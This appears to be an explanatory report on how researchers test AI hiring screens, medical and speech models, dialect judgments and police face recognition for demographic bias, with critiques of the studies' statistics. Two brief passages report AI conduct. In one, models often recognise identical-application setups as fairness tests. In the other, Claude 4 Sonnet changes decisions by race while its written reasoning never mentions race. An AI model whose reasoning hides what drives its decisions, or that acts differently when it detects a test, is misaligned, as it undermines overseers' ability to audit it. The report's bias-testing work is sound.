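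| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favour White names and the only one to favour men by more than chance could explain. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, and ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. The race gaps for Gemini and Grok are weak evidence, since neither is statistically significant after correcting for the fact that 14 models were tested.

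Most pairs get the same answer for both applicants and so can't show which name the model prefers. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs with different answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo there were 1,396 of these:

1. In 953 pairs (b), the White name got a yes and the Black name a no.
2. In 443 pairs (c), it was the other way round.
3. If the name made no difference, each kind should be about equally common, with around 698 pairs.
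4. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186.

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. If the name made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and chance alone would almost never produce a value of 186. The gap is the difference of 510 pairs divided by all 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The pairs aren't fully independent because four share each job posting, but the researchers allowed for this and reached the same conclusion.

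Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' own figure is 2.1 points, almost identical to GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. But employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%, too many for it to be much use to an employer as a screener. It rejected roughly 8% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names.

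Names can also affect a model's answers when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total, but these favored Black and White names nearly equally often. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs, but these clearly favored Black names. Some of GPT-oss-120b's differences may be random, because a model's answers can vary even at zero temperature. Its results also deserve less weight because it said yes to 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt and postings were supposedly the same. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

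### Whether later training reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model to match human preferences. They propose that models first learned the pro-White pattern found among employers from their original training text, that later training pushed them past neutral, and that better training has since brought them back towards neutral.

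The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after the later training. Gao and colleagues instead compared different models, which also differ in size, maker and initial training text. Size alone might matter a good deal, since the small Llama model had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the larger one had almost none.

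The only model on the "before" side of the comparison is GPT-3.5-turbo, and other research from 2023 doesn't support treating it as typical of its time. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2023 study by Tamkin and colleagues that had already found favouritism towards women and minorities, and Gao and colleagues themselves cite another from that year that found no detectable bias on race or gender. The newest models don't show a steady return to neutral either. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, favoured Black names by more than most of the 2024 models did.

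Gao and colleagues also point out that models favouring White names tend to favour men, as we would expect if the two biases shared a cause. This pattern depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is slightly below zero. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest gap in favour of women and no significant gap on race.

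Using a single prompt is another weakness, and results from other tests suggest it matters. Vohra and Ravikiran submitted applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between White names and another group's names was significant after correction. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

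To check that their test could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to the medical rankings. The test measured an added gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The researchers used only 12 basic applications in each area. The result is good evidence against large gaps under short, plain prompts, but weaker evidence against small ones.

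Researchers found another problem when they showed models four identical applications under four names. The models ranked all four equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They gave that description only 2% of the time when the applicants also differed in quality, so testers who want to see how a model ordinarily behaves should probably avoid putting identical applications side by side.

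The direction of a gap can also depend on the question the tester asks. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. One of the five was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test.

The salary gap isn't due to gender alone, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female ones used words such as "empathetic". The researchers therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the models acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. A model might therefore favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

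### Realistic prompts and larger gaps

Employers who use a chatbot to screen applicants would probably tell it something about the company and how selective to be. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such details affect bias. They used real information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest Black or White, male or female applicants. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

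With a simple prompt, these instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With details about Meta, for example, the gap between Black and White applicants on Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

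Removing phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's description made little difference, even though such phrases might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning.

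*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with Japanese prompts and résumés in the standard Japanese format. All five favoured women even when the prompt told them to disregard the applicant's name and gender, which supports the finding that such instructions are unreliable.

These gaps are much larger than those in Gao and colleagues' test, and the longer prompts are a likely reason. Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts were also short, so their result doesn't show that newer models would stay neutral in a realistic setting. But Karvonen and Marks left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would normally include, and the models they tested are now old.

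### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers often find that a concept such as gender corresponds to a particular direction in these numbers, so that moving along it makes the text look more male or more female to the model. The method finds the directions for race and gender and moves every applicant to the same neutral position on each:

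1. Run the model on short invented decision scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for the Black and White versions separately.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction for race, scale it to account for how much each number normally varies, and give it a length of 1. Call the result u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint between them b.
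4. Whenever the model reads a new application, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The term v · u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the White average is at 4 and the Black average is at 2, so b is 3. Activations at 3.8 and 2.1 would both move to 3, while their components at right angles to the direction would stay the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer.

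The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1, on the four open models where the researchers tried it. They also tested applications that replaced names with membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though the directions it used came from scenarios with names and other explicit signs of race.

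Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder version of the method, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

The results are promising, but no independent team seems to have published a replication. An earlier, related method reduced bias by only about half and transferred poorly to new prompts. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White, male and female applicants. The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer can't make it through an ordinary chatbot subscription. For the most widely used commercial models, only the developer could make it.

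### Why a 2024 study found a strong preference for White names

The most quoted result in the opposite direction comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), for which Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Search tools use these models to find relevant pages, and a recruiter could use one to find résumés that resemble a job description.

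The researchers put different names on 554 résumés and compared each version with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They measured the similarity between a résumé's numbers (a) and a job description's numbers (d) as:

similarity = (a · d) ÷ (|a| × |d|)

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) then selected the 10% of resumes most similar to each job description and tested whether one group appeared more often than chance would explain. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests. White names had an advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men never had an advantage over White men.

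These percentages show how often a model favoured one group, not by how much. A model that selected slightly more White applicants in every occupation would favour White names in 100% of tests. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, therefore reanalysed the data to measure the size of the gaps. For one of the models, they compared how often White and Black men appeared among the top 50 candidates. On average, the lower selection rate was 76.3% of the higher one, and this ratio was below the four-fifths mark in 55% of cases.

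Even this probably overstates the effect. The calculation always divides the lower rate by the higher, so luck can only lower the ratio. If someone drew 50 people at random from two large groups of equal size, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 48% of the time. The right comparison depends on how the researchers assembled the candidates, but 55% is closer to chance than it sounds. The original significance tests are better evidence that the models had a preference.

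The models may also have responded partly to how familiar a name was. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black male names. Familiarity can't explain why Black women's names usually did better than Black men's, though, since the two sets were about equally common.

The Washington results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues because the two tests measured different things. Gao and colleagues asked chatbots to judge one applicant at a time, and a small preference changes the answer only when the model is close to undecided. Embedding models rank applicants, so a tiny difference in similarity can move someone across the cut-off. Developers train embedding models to represent documents, but they give chatbots further training in how to respond, which Gao and colleagues credit with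 the reversal. A company could use an embedding model to pick out a few hundred résumés and a chatbot to assess them, in which case testing only the chatbot would miss any bias in the first step.

### What a name swap can't show about a hiring system

A matched test detects disparate treatment because the paired applications differ only in a sign of the applicant's group. Disparate impact goes undetected, since a neutral rule gives both applications the same result. Swapping names would have missed the racial gaps in the pymetrics records because those models never received a name.

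A résumé can also reveal someone's background through details other than their name. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested whether models could identify applicants' ethnic and cultural backgrounds from résumés without names. The paper cautions that being able to do this doesn't show that a model would use the information in a hiring decision. The alumni network test suggests that some models do, so an employer can't assume that hiding names is enough to prevent bias.

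Most of these researchers tested a model with their own prompts, not a product that employers buy. A product may add instructions that outsiders can't see, screen people out before the model reads anything, or combine the model's score with others. A recruiter may then ignore the recommendation. The percentages also describe invented applicants, so a gap of 1 percentage point doesn't mean that 1% of real Black or White applicants lost an interview. The real effect depends on who applies and how many of them are close to the cutoff for an interview.

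Sending fictitious applications through an employer's own website would test more of the system, including software that the tester can't inspect. Kline and colleagues did this and found that racial gaps varied little between the outside companies that ran employers' hiring websites. This suggests that screening software wasn't the main reason some employers discriminated more than others. But they finished the study before ChatGPT's release, so their results don't cover employers' later use of language models.

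## Testing medical advice, speech and chat with matched cases

Researchers test medical, speech and chat systems much as they test hiring, by changing the detail that signals a person's group and keeping everything else the same. In a job application, that detail is usually a name. In other settings, it may be a note that a patient is Black and homeless, a speaker's accent, a tenant's use of dialect in writing, or a user's name stored by a chatbot. Matching cases is harder here than in hiring, because a patient's sex can matter to a diagnosis and two speakers rarely differ only in accent. Most of the tests also give a language model a made-up role, such as emergency doctor, instead of using a product that patients or callers use.

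### Emergency cases with 32 patient descriptions

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the best-known medical test, a 2025 study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They took 1,000 emergency department cases and wrote 32 versions of each, with the same clinical details but different patient backgrounds. Nine language models, in a simulated clinical role, produced over 1.7 million recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health.

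The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones.

The most quoted result is that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as necessary. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) explains that the comparison is with clinical need. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou repeats the figure as a comparison with other patients, but that ratio could be much smaller. Suppose doctors would refer 5% of patients, and a model refers 33% of gay patients and 20% of everyone else. It refers gay patients 6.6 times as often as necessary, but only 1.65 times as often as other patients.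 The rest of the excess comes from referring too many patients in general. Omar and colleagues also ran each case without any background details, which makes it possible to separate this general over-referral from the difference between groups.

Later studies found the same pattern in other specialties. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases, each in one version without a patient background and 33 versions with one. Mental health referrals again varied most. Compared with the version without a background, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients.

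An odds ratio of 1.63 multiplies the odds of referral, not the percentage of patients referred. If a model referred 20% of patients without a stated background, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.63 gives about 0.41, which corresponds to 29% of patients. The increase was significant for homeless patients of every race, so housing seems to have mattered here regardless of race.

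Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, collected 2.04 million responses from 12 models and also found the largest differences in mental health referrals. Together, the three studies show that the result holds across complaints and models. But they share authors and a basic design, and all put models in a simulated role, so the same result from a separate team with its own cases and prompts would be stronger confirmation.

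### When a difference is medically justified

A matched test treats any difference between versions as possible bias, which assumes that the right answer is the same for all of them. In medicine it sometimes isn't. A woman of childbearing age with sudden pain in the lower abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, so a model should suggest a pregnancy test for her and not for a man with the same symptoms. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so referring them slightly more often might be sensible. It is much harder to think of a medical reason for giving richer patients more scans, although an unnecessary scan doesn't benefit them.

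In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how models sort emergency patients by urgency (triage). They assumed that any change in urgency with a patient's race or sex was bias, because the Emergency Severity Index, a standard triage scale, has no explicit rules based on either. They acknowledge that sex in particular can justify a different decision, so some of the gaps they counted may be defensible.

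It is safer to decide the right answer before the test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently use published clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. The researchers could then compare how often the chatbot underestimated the urgency for Black and white patients. A higher rate of that mistake for one group would be hard to justify medically.

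Comparing a chatbot's answers with the right answers can miss unequal treatment. Half of Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 cases had two acceptable levels of urgency. In those cases, a chatbot could choose the more urgent level for every white patient and the less urgent one for every Black patient without making an error. Testers therefore need to compare the groups' answers with each other as well as with the physicians' answers.

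Some studies have no correct answers to compare a model's answers with. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, tested whether a patient's stated race or sex changes how models interpret dental X-rays. They didn't check whether the recommendations were correct, so they describe their results as sensitivity to demographic cues rather than clinical bias. Their test can show that a model recommends more invasive treatment for one group, but not whether that group gets too much treatment or the others get too little.

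### Race and sex together in emergency triage

In a study published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues looked at combinations of race and sex. They started with 205 real emergency patients from a public hospital dataset and removed those with mostly missing data. They then wrote 12 versions of each remaining patient's case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, making 2,280 versions in all. Seven models, instructed to act as triage experts, rated each version from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent).

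The average levels from Claude 3 Sonnet show why the combinations matter. A lower number means higher priority:

| Race in the patient description | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.10 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Black | 2.71 | 2.52 | 0.19 |
| American Indian | 3.00 | 2.79 | 0.22 |
| Native Hawaiian | 2.86 | 2.60 | 0.26 |
| Hispanic | 2.93 | 2.55 | 0.38 |
| Asian | 3.10 | 2.64 | 0.45 |

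Overall, the model gave women higher priority than men by about 0.27 levels, but this gap was more than four times as large among Asian people as among White people. The widest gap in the study was on GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05.

These gaps are the opposite of the usual disparities in healthcare, just as many of the gaps in the hiring tests are the opposite of the usual discrimination by employers. Lee and colleagues suggest that later safety training may have caused them, but they didn't test this.

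The paper also overstates how general the pattern is. It says White men were the least favoured group in all seven models, but its own averages show this in only three. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave White men the second-highest priority of the 12 groups. The paper also describes bias as "rampant across all models", although Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini had no significant gaps.

The averages also appear to come from different numbers of patients. The 2,280 versions imply 190 patients, but every average for Claude 3 Sonnet is consistent with 42 patients, and every average for GPT-4o-mini with 65. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. If some models gave usable answers for only a minority of patients, the largest gaps in the study are based on the least data.

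Asking the models to reason step by step reduced most of the gaps. On GPT-4o-mini, the difference between White men and Native Hawaiian women fell from 0.66 levels to 0.23. But in a separate test on hospital records, step-by-step instructions lowered agreement with the nurses' original decisions from 57% to 51%. The nurses made mistakes too, so this may not be a real loss of accuracy, but a hospital would want to find out before using step-by-step reasoning to reduce the gaps. All seven models tested are now old.

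### Small shifts on dental X-rays

Saravi and colleagues tested the newer models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told each model to act as an experienced oral surgeon and examine 705 X-rays. The patient was always 42 years old, with private insurance and the same complaint, and only the stated race and sex changed.

All three models changed some recommendations, but only slightly. On a five-point scale from monitoring to surgery, GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was on average 0.052 points more invasive for Hispanic patients than for patients whose race and sex were "Not stated". Gemini's shift for Black patients was 0.026 points. If every change was a single step up the scale, GPT-5.4 would have recommended more invasive treatment for about one in 19 Hispanic patients, and Gemini for about one in 38 Black patients.

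The researchers used two controls, one with the race and sex fields marked "Not stated" and one without those fields. Some models' recommendations also differed between the two controls, so merely including the fields can affect an answer. A tester with only one control could mistake part of that effect for a response to race.

The models also rarely agreed on the diagnosis. Saravi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.009 to 0.159 across pairs of models. A dental patient's treatment would therefore depend far more on which model the dentist used than on the race in the patient's file. The low agreement also raises doubts about how well the models read the X-rays.

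### A health chatbot in public use

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which has reached millions of users. They wrote each of their 60 cases in 16 versions, making 960 prompts. The versions varied the patient's race (Black or white), their sex, whether they had trouble getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms.

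Neither race nor sex had a significant effect. The chatbot underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. But these figures come from only 19 errors for Black patients and 16 for white patients, so the data are consistent with anything from an 8-point gap against white patients to a 14-point gap against Black patients.

Ramaswamy and colleagues say they can't draw a firm conclusion about fairness from their data, yet elsewhere they describe the product as resistant to demographic bias. The first statement is more accurate. If the true gap were 2.7 points, a simple comparison of two separate groups would need about 2,800 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Matching lowers the number needed, but this test was still far too small to rule out gaps of the size that other studies report.

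In one test case, a 23-year-old had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment. The chatbot failed to send the patient to the emergency department in four of eight answers when he was Black and one of eight when he was white. With so few answers, a split at least that uneven would happen about 28% of the time even if race made no difference. The researchers chose the case as an illustration, so it justifies testing more versions but is not evidence of a pattern.

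The test did find serious problems that affected patients of both races. In clear emergencies, 52% of the chatbot's answers gave advice that was not urgent enough, and most of these answers were about one patient with severe asthma. An audit that checked only for differences between groups would have missed this.

The prompts also made the chatbot choose one of four levels of urgency. A real user would usually describe their symptoms less clearly and get a longer answer with several "if" clauses. The test did not measure whether that longer advice differed between groups.

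### Accents in speech systems

A speech system can disadvantage someone by misrecognizing their words, or by recognizing them correctly but responding differently because of the person's voice. Testers have to separate the two problems because better transcription would fix only the first.

Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the leading transcription systems get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers' words. Companies use such systems to transcribe and score job interviews, schools use them in reading tests, and doctors use them to take notes during appointments. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate counts every error equally, but the effect of an error depends on the word. A program that scores interviews on keywords might ignore a missing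 "the" but mark down an applicant whose job title was transcribed wrongly.

Newer speech models respond directly to audio, so they can react to an accent even when they understand every word. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on five open-ended tasks, using recordings of real people, and measured how much the mix of answers differed between accents. In a check on a second set of recordings, the average difference was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The main test showed the same pattern, so an auditor who tested these models only for hiring would have seen the smallest effect.

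The second collection had only 24 speakers, and with so few people for each accent, an unusual voice or a poor microphone can look like an effect of accent. Still, the models ranked similarly by accent sensitivity in both collections, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. That would be unlikely if the differences came only from a few odd recordings.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares the quality of advice that models give to speakers with six accents. A language model judged the answers. On LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for speakers with a Southern British accent than for those with an Eastern European one. On Qwen3-Omni, the largest gap was 0.14 points. 88% of comparisons on respectfulness ended in a tie, so a user with an Eastern European accent might get worse advice from LFM2-Audio without noticing anything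 wrong with its tone.

A second method found much less difference between accents. The judge picked the best and worst answers in each group, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how often each accent would come first. With six accents and no bias, each would come first 16.7% of the time. The estimates ranged from 15.1% to 18.4%, and no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. The gap on LFM2-Audio may be real, but the evidence for an accent effect across these models is weak.

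The kind of question may also affect the results. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), nine models answered spoken multiple-choice questions. Demographic factors such as the speaker's gender had relatively little effect, while the language and the order of the options had a large effect. Multiple-choice questions give a model less room than requests for advice to treat speakers differently. All three studies tested models on experimental tasks rather than testing products the public uses.

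### Dialect in writing

People can reveal their background in writing as well, through grammar and vocabulary. Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have studied how listeners judge speech with the matched guise technique, in which people rate recordings of the same words in different accents. *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) describes experiments from the late 1990s onwards in which researchers phoned US landlords about advertised apartments. Callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income.

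In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a test of how language models respond to African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the models they tested. The models had to make hypothetical decisions about a person based only on a sample of that person's language. They were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs, a criminal conviction and a death sentence for speakers of African American English. But they described African Americans much more positively when the prompt mentioned race openly.

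Training on human preferences hadn't solved the problem, and it could widen the gap between what models wrote about race and how they judged dialect. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, who co-wrote the study, compared the companies' efforts to "whack-a-mole" because they had mainly fixed the faults that critics pointed out. The tests gave the models a simulated role, and those models are now very old.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University ran a newer test, which won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) explains the design:

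1. The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences. Each set expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin.
2. They gave the sentences to ten open-weight models, whose internal files anyone can download.
3. Each model judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate.
4. The researchers measured how strongly the model associated the writer with words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable".

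The test produced more than half a million scores, based on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Suppose a model gives "reliable" a 2% chance after the Standard American sentence and a 1% chance after the Pidgin one. It may write the same final answer about both people, but it has linked the Pidgin speaker less strongly with reliability.

Earlier work compared Standard American English with African American English, which can't show whether a model reacts to race or to the low prestige of a dialect. The Nigerian varieties help separate the two because Nigerian Standard English is prestigious and its speakers are mostly Black. Prestige would be the more likely explanation if a model marked down Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, and race or nationality would be more likely if it marked down both.

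Abdullah and Orji found that models associate the dialects with different stereotypes. They argue that dialect must be the cause, because the four versions of each sentence mean the same thing. This argument is mostly convincing, but translating a sentence into dialect can also change how formal or friendly it sounds. Nigerian Pidgin is probably also much rarer than American English in the models' training text, and a model may respond differently to text it handles less well.

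As in hiring, a small difference would matter more on a rental platform that ranks tenants by these probabilities than on one that uses only a final "accept" or "reject". The test put models in a simulated housing role, so it doesn't show how often real platforms have turned people away.

### A stored name in ChatGPT

A chatbot can also store a user's name for later conversations. In 2024 OpenAI studied whether a stored name changed ChatGPT's answers. Its researchers took real requests, generated answers to each one under different names, and had a language model compare the answers. Because the requests came from ChatGPT users, this was closer to a test of a product in use than most of the medical and speech studies were.

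The overall quality of ChatGPT's answers didn't differ between names associated with different genders or races. When the answers differed, OpenAI classed fewer than 1% of the differences as harmful stereotypes. In one example, users asked for simple projects for "ECE". ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user named William. Stereotypes were more common in long, open-ended tasks, especially writing stories.

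The 1% is a share of the differences between answers, not of all conversations. It also depends on the language model that judged those differences. That model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones, so the figure for race is less certain. OpenAI has replaced the tested models several times since, so neither figure describes ChatGPT today. Outsiders can open accounts under different names and send their own prompts, but they can't repeat the test on users' real private requests.

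## Testing face recognition for unequal errors

Audits of face recognition compare how often the software makes mistakes on real people from different groups. They use this method because a tester can't change a person's race in a photograph and keep the same face, the way they could change only the name on a job application. These audits have an advantage over most audits in hiring or medicine because there is a definite right answer to whether two photographs show the same person.

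### How a face search works

Police mostly use face recognition after a crime, to put a name to a face. A search of this kind has five steps:

1. An officer submits a probe image of the unknown person, for example a still from a doorbell camera.
2. The software compares that face with every face in a reference database, such as the photographs police take of people in custody.
3. Each comparison produces a similarity score.
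4. The software drops every face that scores below a threshold and returns the others as a candidate list, with the best match first.
5. Officers look at the candidates and decide whether any of them is the person in the probe image.

Live face recognition works similarly, except that the probe images come from a camera in the street and the database is a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The system alerts officers when a passer-by's best match scores above the threshold.

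Testers measure two rates, each on its own kind of search:

- True positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database
- False positive identification rate = searches that return somebody ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

False positives and missed matches harm different people. In a search after a crime, a false positive affects a stranger whose photograph is in the database and who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. With live cameras, a false positive can lead officers to stop a passer-by, and the police may also wrongly record the person on the watchlist as having been there. A missed match benefits someone avoiding arrest, but it can harm a victim, or a missing child whom the police fail to find.

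### The test of the UK's national database

All UK police forces can search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The company Cognitec supplies the software that compares the faces. In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute.

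The test used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. Of the 401, 168 were White, 111 Black and 98 Asian. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches with the person in the database and 3,914 with the person left out.

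With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. That is 99.9%, and almost the same for every group. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, so every search for a person who wasn't in the database produced a list of strangers. A threshold is what allows the software to return nothing, and once the laboratory applied one, the groups separated:

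| Threshold | False positives: White | Asian | Black | True positives: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% |

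At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds nearly everyone it should, whatever their race, but returns strangers far more often for Black and Asian people than for White people. At 0.90 it returns no strangers, but it misses about 13% of the Black people it should find, 9% of the White people and 2% of the Asian people. An auditor who tested at only one of these thresholds would therefore miss either the bias in false positives or the bias in missed matches.

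Both biases come from the same similarity scores. The software tends to score photographs of two different Black women higher than photographs of two different White men, so a lenient threshold falsely matches Black women more often. It also tends to score two photographs of the same Black man lower than two photographs of the same Asian man, so a strict threshold wrongly rejects Black men more often. The test doesn't show why the scores differ.

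The two biases also affect different people within a racial group. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. At 0.80, the false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

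Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women. That ratio is correct at a threshold of 0.80 (9.9% against 0.1%) but very imprecise, because the figure for White women seems to rest on a single search out of about 800. The rate for Black women is also uncertain. It comes from 60 people, and the laboratory's standard error of 2.6 percentage points implies a range of roughly 5% to 15%, though even 5% is far above the rate for White women. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about 5 but widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 57, so the ratio alone would make the more lenient setting look fairer.

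### From the test to real searches

The false positive rates in the table don't apply to the real database, which is about 100 times the size of the test database. Every additional photograph is another chance for a stranger to look similar. In a later test of other software, the laboratory assumed that the false positive rate rises in proportion to the size of the database as long as the rate is low. If that holds here, the rate for White people at 0.80 would be around 4% instead of 0.04%, and the rates for Black and Asian people would also be much higher than in the table.

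The zeros at 0.90 need the same caution. A system whose true rate of false positives is nearly 0.1% could still produce none in 3,914 searches, and that rate could rise to several percent in a database of 19 million.

The photographs were also better than most that police use. The faces were in focus, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, whereas police often search with footage from security cameras and dashcams. A blurred photograph of the right person gets a lower score, so a strict threshold would probably miss more people in real use than it did in the test.

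Who ends up on candidate lists also depends on whom the police search for, because a false match usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory estimated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in probe images matched recent arrest figures. The first column below comes from those arrest figures, and the second shows who would appear at the top of the list when the right person wasn't in the database:

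| Group | Share of people searched for | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

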